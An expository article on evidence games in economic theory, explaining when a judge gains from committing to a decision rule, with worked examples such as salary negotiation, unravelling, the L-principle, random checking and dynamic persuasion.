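# Whether a judge gains from committing in advance to a decision rule in evidence games

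## What does it mean for a judge to commit to a decision rule?

In game theory, an evidence game is a model of persuasion in which an informed party, the advocate, chooses which of its evidence to show to an uninformed party, the judge. The advocate can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. The judge then makes a decision that matters to both. Economists use such games to study job candidates facing employers, firms reporting to investors, sellers describing their goods and litigants in court. Their papers usually call the advocate a sender, speaker or agent, and the judge a receiver, listener or principal.

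A judge commits to a decision rule by announcing beforehand how it will respond to every possible presentation by the advocate, and keeping to the announcement even where it would later prefer not to. Without commitment, the judge looks at what the advocate has shown and then does whatever seems best. Legal systems rely partly on commitment. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, treat constitutions, precedents and rules of evidence as commitments that shape what the parties bring to court. The power to commit is valuable in most strategic settings, but in evidence games the judge often gains nothing from it.

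### Types and what they can prove

An advocate's type is everything the advocate privately knows, including what evidence the advocate holds. The judge knows how likely each type is but not which type the advocate is. The type determines which messages the advocate can send. A message is verifiable evidence if only some types can send it, because sending it rules out the others.

Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates this with a piano. Someone who can play may play or decline, but someone who cannot play can only decline. Playing therefore proves the ability. Declining proves nothing because both types can do it, and no message would prove that a person cannot play. Cheap talk is a message that every type can send at no cost, such as the bare claim "I play well". When all types want the same thing from the judge, cheap talk cannot tell them apart because every type would send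 whichever message earned the highest reward, as Hart and colleagues point out.

A type thus has two characteristics: how the judge would want to treat it, and what evidence it can show. These can vary independently. For example, an author who has a rejection letter has more evidence than an author who has none, but the letter makes the author look worse.

Many results in this field assume normality, which means that an advocate can present all of its evidence at once. Formally, each type has one message that proves as much as all of its messages together. In Lipman's example where normality fails, applicants may play classical music, blues, both or neither, but each has time for only one piece. An applicant who plays both can prove either skill but not the combination. Under normality, an advocate who presents little evidence either has little or chose to show little.

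Normality also makes it easier to search for the best rule, because the revelation principle then lets the judge consider only rules under which every type reports honestly and shows all its evidence. Imitation limits the judge's choice among these rules, since a type that holds all of another type's evidence can pass for it. The rule must therefore give the first type an outcome it likes at least as much as the one the second type gets.

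### Two orders of play

Suppose first that the decision comes last. Chance draws the advocate's type, the advocate makes a presentation, and the judge sees the presentation and decides. The standard prediction for this order of play is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each side and a belief for the judge after every possible presentation, which together meet these conditions:

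- No type of advocate could do better with a different presentation, given how the judge responds.
- The judge always gives an ex post response, meaning the decision that is best for it given what it believes after seeing the presentation.
- The judge's beliefs follow from the advocate's strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever that strategy ever produces the presentation in question.

Bayes' rule does not determine what a judge should believe after a presentation that no type was expected to make. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, distinguish a weak version of the equilibrium concept, which allows any belief in such cases, from a stronger one, in which the judge must at least rule out whatever the evidence disproves. Evidence games need the stronger version, because otherwise a judge could see proof of a fact and still disbelieve it. Nash equilibrium is looser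 still. It requires only that each side do its best against the other's strategy, and it allows some odd behaviour. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a buyer who resolves to ignore a salesman and a salesman who therefore reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but this equilibrium requires that the buyer would ignore even very precise information.

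A judge that commits moves first, by fixing a decision rule that specifies its response to every possible presentation. The advocate, who knows the rule and its own type, then chooses what to present. The rule determines the decision, and the judge cannot revise it, so a committed rule may include responses that the judge would regret at the moment of giving them. Some rules are credible, meaning that the judge would follow them even without being bound, because they are its ex post responses in some equilibrium.

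The value of commitment is the judge's expected payoff under the best committed rule minus its payoff in its best equilibrium without commitment. This value cannot be negative, because the judge can always commit to the rule it follows in that equilibrium. The advocate's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to that rule, so the judge can secure its equilibrium payoff, and another rule may do better. The argument uses a convention among theorists, which Lipman follows in defining the payoff under commitment, that when several presentations are equally good for the advocate, the advocate picks the one the judge prefers. A judge who commits to a bad rule can still do worse than it would without commitment.

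A different literature covers commitment by the advocate. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender chooses what information to generate and commits to revealing the outcome, while the receiver remains free to act as it likes. The focus is on how much the sender gains from being able to commit, which does not settle what a judge would gain from committing to a decision rule.

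### Why silence arouses suspicion

A judge without commitment can still draw conclusions from what the advocate leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller, who knows the number, may be vague but may not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

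The general argument is known as unravelling. Suppose several types stay silent and the judge treats them all according to their average. The best of them is worth more than the average, so it gains by proving what it is. This lowers the average for the rest, which gives the next best type a reason to speak, and the process continues until only the worst type, which has nothing to gain by speaking, is left. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer presumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

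When unravelling is complete, the judge gains nothing from committing to a rule, because it already decides as it would if it knew the advocate's type, and no rule can improve on that.

Unravelling has demanding conditions, though. The advocate must gain from every improvement in the judge's opinion. Lipman notes that this can fail when the judge only accepts or rejects, since an advocate whom the judge would accept anyway has no reason to show anything. The judge must also know that the advocate had something to show. Milgrom stated that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested instead letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but did not develop the idea.

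Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is the structure now called Dye evidence, in which the advocate can either prove its type exactly or prove nothing, and the judge does not know which. An advocate who stays silent may have no proof to give, so the judge cannot be sure it is hiding something.

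How partial depends on a cut-off. Write v for the value that the judge would like its decision to match, and v\* for the judge's estimate of that value after silence. An advocate with proof shows it only if v is above v\*. The silent group therefore contains everyone without evidence, together with everyone whose evidence would reveal a value of v\* or less, and the judge's estimate has to be right for that group:

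v\* = E[v | no evidence, or v ≤ v\*]

Exactly one number satisfies the definition, although it looks circular because the estimate and the group that stays silent determine each other. Types below the cut-off pool with those who have no evidence by making the same presentation, so the judge cannot tell them apart.

### The dean and the professor

Hart and colleagues work through a small case of Dye evidence in which a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The professor wants as much as possible. The dean wants the salary to equal the professor's value, because overpaying wastes money and underpaying may drive the professor elsewhere. The professor may or may not have evidence to show, such as a decision on a recent paper.

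| Professor's type | Probability | Value | Can present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 0.25 | 90 | The good evidence, or nothing |
| No evidence | 0.5 | 60 | Nothing |
| Bad evidence | 0.25 | 30 | The bad evidence, or nothing |

Take the dean without commitment first. Only one type can show good evidence, so the dean pays 90 for it, and likewise 30 for bad evidence. Silence is harder to price. The professor with no evidence is always silent. Even if the professor with good evidence joined in and the one with bad evidence did not, silence would be worth only 70 on average, so the holder of good evidence prefers to show it and collect 90. The holder of bad evidence gets 30 by showing it and more than that by saying nothing. The silent group therefore consists of the types worth 60 and 30, and the dean pays its average:

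(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / (0.5 + 0.25) = 37.5 / 0.75 = 50

This is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The dean's suspicion lowers a silent professor's pay from 60 to 50, and the size of the drop depends on how common evidence is. If 90% of professors held evidence, again split equally between good and bad, a silent professor would get about 35. If only 10% did, a silent professor would get about 58.

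The dean underpays the professor with no evidence by 10 and overpays the one with bad evidence by 20. The dean's loss, measured by expected squared error, is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 150.

To see whether commitment helps the dean, suppose she chooses the salary for each presentation in advance, to minimise expected squared error. Good evidence should still earn 90. Let s be the salary for silence and b the salary that the holder of bad evidence ends up with. Ideally the dean would set s at 60 and b at 30, but the holder of bad evidence can always stay silent and collect s, so b can't be lower than s.

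Nor would the dean want b to be higher than s. If it were, the dean could reduce the error either by lowering b towards 30 or by raising s towards 60. The best rule therefore has b equal to s, and the dean's expected loss is

0.5(s − 60)² + 0.25(s − 30)² = 0.75(s − 50)² + 150

which is smallest at s = 50. The committed dean pays exactly what the uncommitted dean pays, and loses the same 150. The value of commitment is zero.

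| Committed pay for silence | Loss on professors with no evidence | Loss on professors with bad evidence | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| 40 | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 60 | 0 | 225 | 225 |

Commitment is useless here, even though it lets the dean extract more information. Suppose the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and zero for silence. Every professor with evidence then shows it, and the dean learns each professor's type exactly. But the rule also obliges the dean to pay zero to the half of all professors who have no evidence and are worth 60, at an expected loss of 1,800. An uncommitted dean would never carry out this threat, because once only the professors without evidence are silent, the best response to silence is to pay 60. The dean loses nothing from the rule's lack of credibility, since it extracts information only by underpaying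 the professors who could not have provided any.

The row for 60 corresponds to a rule in United States law. The right to remain silent includes a bar on adverse inference, so judges and juries may not hold silence against a defendant. A dean under such a bar would pay 60 for silence, which is both the value of a professor with no evidence and the average value of all professors, and would lose 225 instead of 150. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should allow adverse inferences. That follows if accuracy is the only aim, as it is in their model, but the right is also defended on other grounds, such as preventing coerced confessions, which the model leaves out.

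The dean gains nothing from commitment, but that result depends on what the dean is trying to minimise. Lipman gives a case in which a judge who cares only about being exactly right gains a great deal from commitment, while a judge who minimises squared error gains nothing, though both face the same advocate and evidence. Hart and colleagues prove that the dean's result holds generally for squared error and a wide family of similar aims.

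Their second example shows why commitment has to be compared with the judge's best equilibrium. Evidence games often have several equilibria, as Jiang (2020) notes in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games*. The example replaces the professor who has good evidence with two types. One has only good evidence (probability 0.2, value 102). The other has both good and bad evidence (probability 0.05, value 42) and can show either, both or neither. In one equilibrium, both types show only the good evidence and get 90, their average value, while a professor who shows nothing still gets 50. The dean's expected loss is 294, and no rule the dean could commit to would lower it.

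In another equilibrium, nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60. This equilibrium holds because the dean believes that any professor who showed good evidence would probably be hiding bad evidence too. That belief is far-fetched, since professors with only good evidence are four times as common as those with both, but the definition of equilibrium permits it. The dean's loss is 594. Being able to commit would reduce that loss by 300, although the salaries the dean would commit to would also be credible without commitment if the professor expected the dean to pay them.

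## Why would a judge who can only accept or reject keep to the best rule anyway?

The dean could choose any salary, but many judges can only accept or reject, such as an employer deciding whether to hire a candidate or a court deciding whether to grant a request. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, proved that such a judge also gains nothing from commitment if the number of types is finite. Their proof does not assume normality, so it also covers advocates who hold more evidence than they have time to show.

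In the model, the judge wants to accept some types and reject the others, while every type wants to be accepted. Type x occurs with probability p(x) and makes exactly one statement from its list of available statements. If a type can show two documents together, the pair counts as one statement on its list, so a time limit can be represented by removing the longer combinations from the list.

A decision rule gives each statement s a probability f(s) that the judge accepts after hearing it. The advocate makes whichever available statement has the highest f(s). Write α(x) for that highest probability. The judge errs on an acceptable type with probability 1 − α(x) and on an unacceptable type with probability α(x). The best rule minimises the total error probability:

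Σ p(x)(1 − α(x)) over acceptable types + Σ p(x)α(x) over unacceptable types

Both kinds of mistake count equally here, but the results also hold if some mistakes cost more than others.

### Two facts out of five

Suppose five facts bear on a request. Each favours the advocate with probability one half, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely types. The judge wants to accept if at least three facts are favourable. The advocate has time to show only two facts. If there were time for three, the judge could demand three favourable ones and never err.

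| The judge accepts | Wrongly accepted types | Wrongly rejected types | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two favourable facts | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Two neighbouring facts (1-2, 2-3, 3-4 or 4-5) | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Two facts from the same group, where the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

Under the first rule, the judge accepts all ten types with exactly two favourable facts. Under the second, the judge rejects six of them, but also rejects the type whose favourable facts are 1, 3 and 5, because it has no neighbouring pair to show. Under the third, every acceptable type can persuade the judge, because any three favourable facts must include two in the same group. Only four of the types with exactly two favourable facts have both in one group and can also persuade the judge.

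The grouping has nothing to do with the merits of the request. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest thinking of the facts as the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, with the judge insisting on opinions from two people of the same gender. In another of their examples, an advocate wants to show that the median of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is above 0.5, but can reveal only one of the numbers. An optimal rule is to accept if the first number is above 0.5 and ignore the other two, so a first number of 0.9 is no more persuasive than one of 0.6.

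To prove that no rule beats 4/32, Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the L-principle. If a group of unacceptable types can, between them, make every statement that an acceptable type x can make, then the error probabilities for x and the members of the group must add up to at least 1. This is because x makes some statement that succeeds with probability α(x), and at least one member of the group can make the same statement and so succeed at least as often. The judge therefore wrongly rejects x with probability 1 − α(x) and wrongly accepts that member with probability at least α(x).

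In the example, consider the type whose favourable facts are exactly 1, 2 and 3. It can show any two of them, and so can one of the three types whose favourable facts are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The four error probabilities must add up to at least 1. Ten types have exactly three favourable facts, and each gives an inequality of this kind. Each type with exactly two favourable facts appears in three of the inequalities, because any of the three remaining facts could complete its set. Adding all ten gives

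E₃ + 3E₂ ≥ 10

where E₃ is the sum of the error probabilities over types with exactly three favourable facts, and E₂ is the same sum for types with exactly two. If the judge never uses a lottery, each error probability is 0 or 1. Three errors could then contribute at most 9 to the left-hand side, so there must be at least four.

### Why a lottery over acceptance does not help

Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge cannot gain by accepting some statements only some of the time. The inequality alone suggests that the judge might, because it would allow the error probabilities to total 10/3, which is less than 4, if they could be fractions.

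Suppose a rule accepts some statements with probability 0.3, others with probability 0.7, and the rest always or never. Some types can get at best a 0.3 chance of acceptance. If these types are at least as likely to be acceptable as unacceptable, the judge can raise 0.3 to 0.7 without increasing its expected error. Otherwise, it can lower 0.3 to zero. Either change affects only these types, because every other type either has a better statement or cannot make these statements. The rule now uses one fewer intermediate probability, and the judge can repeat the step until none remain. The judge therefore always has a best rule without lotteries.

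### Would the judge keep to the rule?

So far the judge has had to follow its rule. A judge free to reconsider would ask who is likely to have made the statement it just heard.

Sometimes the judge keeps to the best rule because, given the evidence shown, following it is already the best choice. Suppose an advocate has performed two tasks, and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The judge wants to accept if the scores add up to at least 1, but the advocate can show only one of them. A judge who takes the score at face value and accepts anything above 1/2 errs with probability 1/4. Under the best rule, the judge accepts only scores of at least 2/3 and errs with probability 1/6. Now suppose that the judge has made no commitment and that advocates show their better score. If the judge sees a score of t, the hidden score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to t. The probability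 that the two add up to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t, which exceeds one half exactly when t exceeds 2/3, so the judge uses the same cutoff without having committed to it.

Glazer and Rubinstein's next example is less straightforward. A television producer wants a guest with strong views, whatever those views are, and can either invite the candidate or not.

| Candidate's type | Probability | Can say | Producer wants to |
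|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.2 | "Hawk", or nothing | Invite |
| Dove | 0.2 | "Dove", or nothing | Invite |
| Pretender | 0.3 | "Hawk", "dove", or nothing | Reject |
| Ignorant | 0.3 | Nothing | Reject |

A naive producer who hears "dove" rules out hawks and ignorant candidates. Doves have probability 0.2 and pretenders 0.3, so the candidate is genuine with probability only 0.4, and the producer rejects them. The same reasoning applies to "hawk", so the producer invites nobody and errs on every hawk and dove, with total probability 0.4. The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, which errs only on pretenders, with probability 0.3. The naive producer goes wrong by counting every pretender against both statements, although each pretender can make only one of them.

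Whether a producer who hasn't committed to the best rule would follow it depends on what pretenders say. If they all said "dove", the producer would be right to reject that statement. If half of them said "dove" and half said "hawk", either statement would come from a genuine candidate with probability 0.2/0.35, or 4/7, and the producer would be right to invite. Glazer and Rubinstein call this equal split a knife-edge condition, but with their numbers the producer is willing to invite after either statement if the share q of pretenders who say "dove" is anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Inviting after "dove" requires 0.3q to be at most 0.2, and inviting after "hawk" requires 0.3(1 − q) to be at most 0.2.

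Under the best rule, both statements succeed, so pretenders have no reason of their own to divide in this way. But a lopsided division could not last. If too many of them said "dove", the producer would reject anyone who said "dove" and still accept anyone who said "hawk", so the pretenders would switch to "hawk".

### The bridges argument

The example leaves open whether every problem has a division of the indifferent types that makes the best rule credible. Glazer and Rubinstein show that such a division always exists by translating the problem into one about bridges.

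The judge's problem is like controlling how a crowd crosses a river. Each type of advocate is a group of people whose size matches the type's probability, and each statement is a bridge. Each group can use only certain bridges, and only acceptable types are welcome on the far bank. The judge decides which bridges to open but cannot turn back individuals. The net flow is the number of welcome people who cross minus the number of unwelcome people who do. The judge's error probability equals the total size of the welcome groups minus the net flow, so the best rule is the one with the largest net flow.

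Each bridge now has a guard who can see how many people of each kind have come to it and is free to open or shut it. The guard wants to open the bridge if most of them are welcome and shut it if most are unwelcome, and is content either way if the numbers are equal. The rule is credible if the crowd can be divided among the bridges so that nobody passes up an open bridge for a shut one and every guard is content to follow the rule.

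The proof is by contradiction. It is simplest when every bridge is either open or shut, though Glazer and Rubinstein also cover bridges that open with a probability between 0 and 1.

1. Start with a best rule. Among all the permitted ways of dividing the crowd, choose the one with the fewest misplaced people. At an open bridge, this means the number by which the unwelcome exceed the welcome. At a shut bridge, it means the number by which the welcome exceed the unwelcome. If the total is zero, every guard is content and the rule is credible. Suppose that it is not zero.
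2. Suppose first that some open bridge has an unwelcome majority. Some of the unwelcome people there may be able to use another open bridge, and would not mind switching. If that bridge has a welcome majority, a few of them can move there without upsetting its guard. If its numbers are equal, some of its own unwelcome people may be able to move on to a third bridge, and so on. Whenever such a chain ends at a bridge with a welcome majority, shifting a few people along each link reduces the total in step 1. But that total was already as small as possible, so no such chain exists.
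3. Collect every open bridge with an unwelcome majority, together with every bridge that a chain from one of them reaches. None of these bridges has a welcome majority, so the unwelcome outnumber the welcome in the collection as a whole. The unwelcome people there have no open bridge outside it. If the judge shut the whole collection, all of them would be stranded, along with at most all of the welcome people there. The net flow would rise, which is impossible because the rule was already the best.
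4. Suppose instead that some shut bridge has a welcome majority. Unwelcome people waiting at other shut bridges may be able to wait at this one, directly or through a chain. If moving them would reduce the total in step 1, the division was not the best one. If no such move exists, opening the bridge, and any others linked to it by chains, would let across more welcome people than unwelcome ones. The rule was then not the best one.

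How the crowd divides among the bridges represents the advocate's equilibrium strategy. When a group splits between bridges, as the pretenders do, an advocate of that type chooses at random among statements that serve it equally well. The guards' decisions represent the judge's ex post responses.

Step 4 also shows why the judge gains nothing from commitment. Commitment would help if most of the people waiting at a bridge were welcome, but the judge wanted to keep it shut because it feared that opening it would attract unwelcome people from elsewhere. But anyone the opening would attract cannot cross now, so they lose nothing by waiting at this bridge instead. Once enough of them wait there, welcome people are no longer the majority, and the judge is willing to keep the bridge shut without having committed to it. This reasoning works only when there are two outcomes, and Glazer and Rubinstein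 note that the result can fail when the judge has three actions.

The argument does not yet cover statements that nobody makes. A best rule might reject a statement that only acceptable types can make, if those types all succeed with some other statement. A judge who heard the rejected statement would know that the advocate was acceptable and would accept, despite the rule. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, deals with the same problem by changing the rule so that the judge accepts such statements. This changes no outcome, because those types were already succeeding.

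### Talking first and checking one thing

In the model so far, the advocate chooses what to show, but Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, had earlier studied a judge who chooses what to check. The advocate's type consists of two aspects, such as a worker's performance in each of two previous jobs. The advocate first makes any claim it likes (cheap talk). The judge can then check either aspect at no cost, but not both, before accepting or rejecting. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, compared the two arrangements in the laboratory and found that outcomes differed significantly.

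One of the examples from 2004 concerns a suspect held on the testimony of two witnesses. The suspect's lawyer says the testimonies contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they do, but has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness gave one of three versions of events, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The testimonies agree in three of the nine. Learning what one witness said does not help by itself, since the other witness is still equally likely to have given any of the three versions.

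If the lawyer can predict which witness the judge will investigate, the judge will err in at least two cases out of nine. One way to limit the errors to two is to release the suspect whenever the lawyer can point to a witness who did not give version 1. The judge then errs only when both witnesses gave version 2 or both gave version 3.

The judge does better by asking the lawyer to report both testimonies, tossing a coin to decide which one to check, and releasing the suspect if that testimony matches the report. A lawyer whose witnesses contradict each other can tell the truth and always get the suspect released. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, and the judge catches the lie at least half the time. The expected number of errors falls from 2 to 1.5 out of nine, and the L-principle shows that no rule does better.

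The judge checks only one testimony but learns something useful about both, because the lawyer has to describe both before knowing which one the judge will check. If the lawyer could predict the check, he would tell the truth about that testimony and say whatever was convenient about the other. This also explains why random checking can help when random acceptance cannot. Random acceptance gives the same chance to everyone who makes a given statement, whereas a random check harms only those who have lied.

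Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two aspects and finitely many types, there is always a best rule that needs no lottery beyond one toss of a fair coin. Under this rule, the judge rejects if the advocate admits to being an unacceptable type. Otherwise the judge tosses the coin, and each side has one of three instructions: reject, check the first aspect, or check the second. After a check, the judge accepts if the advocate's report was correct. Both sides may have the same instruction, in which case there is no randomness.

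The best rule also errs with probability at most 1/3. Let δ be the probability that the advocate is acceptable. A judge who rejects everyone errs with probability δ. A judge who checks a random aspect of every favourable report errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because honest advocates always pass and liars pass at most half the time. The smaller of the two is at most 1/3. If the lawyer has to show that the two testimonies agree, again with three possible versions, the judge can do no better than 1/3. Random checking does not help in that case, and rejecting everyone is optimal.

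Randomness also doesn't help in the example of the two scores, where the rule that demands 2/3 is still best even if the advocate can talk first. But with three aspects, random checking can help even when the judge only cares whether enough of them are good. Suppose that each of three facts is equally likely to be favourable or not, and that the judge wants to accept if at least two are favourable. A judge whose check is predictable errs in at least two of the eight possible cases. If the judge instead asks the advocate to name two favourable facts and checks one of them at random, the expected number of errors is 1.5.

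### Is random checking credible?

A judge who tosses a coin has to be willing to follow the result. In the two-witness case, this depends on how dishonest lawyers lie. Suppose each dishonest lawyer chooses with equal probability among the four reports that are true about one testimony and false about the other. The judge hears that the first witness gave version 1 and the second gave version 2. This report could come from an honest lawyer, from a dishonest one whose witnesses both gave version 1, or from a dishonest one whose witnesses both gave version 2. The honest lawyer is four times as likely as either of the others.

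Checking the first witness would expose the lawyer whose witnesses both gave version 2, and checking the second would expose the lawyer whose witnesses both gave version 1. The two lies are equally likely, so the judge has no reason to prefer either check and is willing to decide by tossing the coin. If the report passes, the lawyer is honest with probability 4/5, so the judge is right to release the suspect. Dishonest lawyers succeed half the time with any of the four reports, so they are willing to spread their lies evenly.

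Glazer and Rubinstein show that such a pattern of lying always exists in the two-aspect problem. The judge finds the best rule by solving a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum of error probabilities subject to linear constraints from the L-principle. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint in the first. Here, the values of these variables in the dual's solution give how often each unacceptable type should imitate each acceptable type for the judge to be willing to follow the rule.

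They call the result surprising but do not treat credibility as essential, because a judge might keep to a rule for the sake of its reputation. The equilibrium is also somewhat fragile in practice, because the judge has to randomise evenly even though it gains nothing at that moment from doing so. If a judge fell into the habit of investigating the first witness, lawyers would soon lie only about the second. Commitment does not improve on the best equilibrium, but an enforceable procedure for drawing lots could make that equilibrium easier to sustain.

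Random checking can reveal even more if the advocate's reward varies with the judge's opinion. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) consider a programmer with mathematical skill x and coding skill y who wants an employer to think that x + y is as high as possible. The employer can test only one skill. It asks the programmer what share of the total is mathematical skill, then gives the mathematics test with probability equal to that share. A programmer with x = 0.6 and y = 0.2 should report 0.75. The employer can work out the untested skill from the test result and the reported share, so it learns both skills exactly.

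If the candidate reports 0.5 instead, the mathematics test makes the total look like 1.2 and the coding test makes it look like 0.4. Each happens half the time, so the average is still 0.8. Any other false report also leaves the average unchanged, so the candidate gains nothing by lying. The employer does not need to commit either, because it expects to learn the same thing from both tests and does not mind which one it gives. The method fails when the skills are strict complements. If only the weaker skill counted, the employer would have to test mathematics for certain to deter candidates who can only code, and coding for certain to deter candidates who can only do mathematics.

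Without commitment, how well the judge does can depend on which equilibrium the parties play. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who recommends the best few attributes of a product to a buyer who can check only one. The buyer checks one of the recommended attributes at random and buys if it is good. Each such equilibrium exists only within a certain range of prices. At the top of that range, the buyer would do just as well ignoring the seller and checking any attribute at random, so only the seller benefits from the conversation.

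### Longer conversations

The 2004 model covers two aspects, and the judge checks one of them. Sher extends it to any finite set of types and any evidence. In what he calls dynamic persuasion, the advocate first claims to be a certain type. The judge then rejects outright or asks for one of the statements that this type could make, possibly choosing by lottery. If the advocate makes the requested statement, the judge accepts. Sher proves that a longer or more complicated conversation would not serve the judge better, given the same limit on how much evidence the advocate can present.

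In the example of the five facts, this procedure reduces the expected number of errors to 10/3, which was not possible before. The advocate names three favourable facts, and the judge asks to see two of them, chosen at random. An advocate with three favourable facts can always comply. One with only two has to invent the third, and succeeds only if the judge asks for the two real ones, which has probability 1/3. Ten of the 32 types have exactly two favourable facts, so the expected number of errors is 10/3, compared with 4 for the best rule without conversation. The judge also no longer needs to group the facts arbitrarily.

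The L-principle still holds in dynamic persuasion, but it no longer always identifies the best rule. In Sher's example, there are three facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the advocate can show only one. The judge wants to accept if the number of 1s is even. Without conversation, the best rule is to accept anyone who can show a 0, which errs in three cases out of eight. With conversation, the judge asks the advocate to report all three facts and then checks one at random. Four of the eight types are unacceptable, and each can pass as an acceptable type by lying about a single fact. The check misses that lie with probability 2/3, so the overall error probability is 1/3.

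The L-principle would allow an error probability as low as 1/4. Take the acceptable type with three 0s and the three unacceptable types that each have a single 1. Any two of these liars can between them make every statement open to the acceptable type. If the judge always accepts the acceptable type, the L-principle therefore requires each pair of liars to have success probabilities that add up to at least 1, which a probability of 1/2 for each liar would satisfy. But the judge chooses which fact to ask about with the same probabilities for all three liars, and whichever fact the judge chooses, the judge catches one liar and accepts the other two. Their success probabilities must therefore add up to 2, an average of 2/3 each.

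Sher shows exactly when this difficulty can arise in problems where the advocate can reveal up to k of n facts. The L-principle is guaranteed to give the right answer only when n − k = 1, as in the 2004 model, so that at most one fact has to stay hidden. For other problems, Sher replaces the L-principle with a linear programme that has an explicit constraint that no unacceptable type can gain by imitating an acceptable one. Sher again derives the advocate's lies from the programme's dual and uses them to prove that the best dynamic rule is credible in every finite problem. A judge who can only accept or reject therefore still gains nothing from commitment, even when the L-principle is not enough to find the best rule.

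Sher also identifies a condition, which he calls foresight, under which conversation and random requests bring no benefit. Each acceptable type must have one statement that is hardest to fake, meaning that any unacceptable type able to make it could also make all of the acceptable type's other statements. The judge and the advocate then both know which statement the advocate should present. Normality guarantees foresight, because an advocate who can present all of its evidence at once has no statement that is harder to fake.

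### Finding the best rule

A judge who does not need to commit may still have trouble working out the best rule. Sher proves that the problem without conversation is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case in reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, show that even approximate solutions are hard to find. If the judge's payoff is the probability of deciding correctly, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed margin above half of the best possible payoff. Guaranteeing half is easy, since either accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is right at least half the time. With conversation, the judge can use lotteries, and an ordinary linear programme finds the best rule quickly.

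Hoefer and colleagues also give a fast method for finding an equilibrium of the game without commitment, but that equilibrium may not be the best one for the judge. In the worst equilibrium, the judge's payoff can be as low as half the payoff with commitment. The television producer's problem has a bad equilibrium too, in which every candidate stays silent, the producer invites nobody, and the producer would assume that anyone who expressed a view was a pretender. The producer is then right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7. Announcing that anyone with a view will be invited could move candidates to the better equilibrium. If they believed the announcement and pretenders divided evenly between the two views, the producer would have no reason to break it.

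## Does the result hold when the judge can choose among many responses?

Many judges decide more than whether to accept. An employer sets a salary, and a court that convicts someone chooses a sentence. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a judge who can only accept or reject gains nothing from commitment, and they commented that having just two responses was important for the result. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, showed that the result depends on a kind of concavity, which every problem with two responses has.

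Write u(a) for the advocate's payoff when the judge gives response a, and w(a, t) for the judge's payoff when it gives that response to type t. Sher's condition is that the judge's payoff is a concave transformation of the advocate's:

w(a, t) = c_t(u(a)), where each c_t is a concave function

A function is concave if its slope never increases. The condition therefore requires that, as the judge gives the advocate more, each further step helps the judge no more than the step before, or hurts it at least as much. A dean who minimises squared error meets the condition if the professor's payoff equals the salary. Raising a salary that is far too low helps a lot, raising one that is nearly right helps a little, and raising a salary beyond the professor's value does more and more harm. With only two responses the condition always holds, because a straight line joins any two points and is concave.

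### Why the judge does not need lotteries

Suppose a rule answers some presentation with a lottery over responses. If the advocate likes some single response exactly as much as the lottery, the judge can substitute that response without giving any type a reason to present something else. Concavity implies that the judge likes the single response at least as much as the lottery, so the judge can replace every such lottery without losing anything.

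The condition compares the judge's payoff with the advocate's, so it is not enough that the judge dislikes risk. In the case of the dean and the professor, the best rule without lotteries pays 50 for silence and costs the dean an expected squared error of 150. Now suppose the professor would rather have 48 for certain than toss a coin for 45 or 55. The dean can announce the coin toss for silence and a certain 48 for bad evidence, and a professor with bad evidence will then show it. The expected squared error is 125 on a professor with no evidence and 324 on one with bad evidence, so the total is

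0.5 × 125 + 0.25 × 324 = 143.5

The dean gains from the lottery because it bothers the professor more than it bothers her. She also needs commitment, because once professors with bad evidence show it, she would rather pay them 30 and the silent ones 60.

### Why the judge does not need commitment

Lipman presents a general theorem, proved with Ben-Porath and Dekel, that connects lotteries and commitment. Suppose both sides have finitely many strategies, the judge can use lotteries, and the advocate has only one best reply to the judge's best rule. Then the judge will not want to depart from that rule after seeing the presentation. If it did want to, it could announce in advance that it would depart with some small probability. A small enough probability would leave the advocate's best reply unchanged, so the judge would do better than under its best rule, which is impossible.

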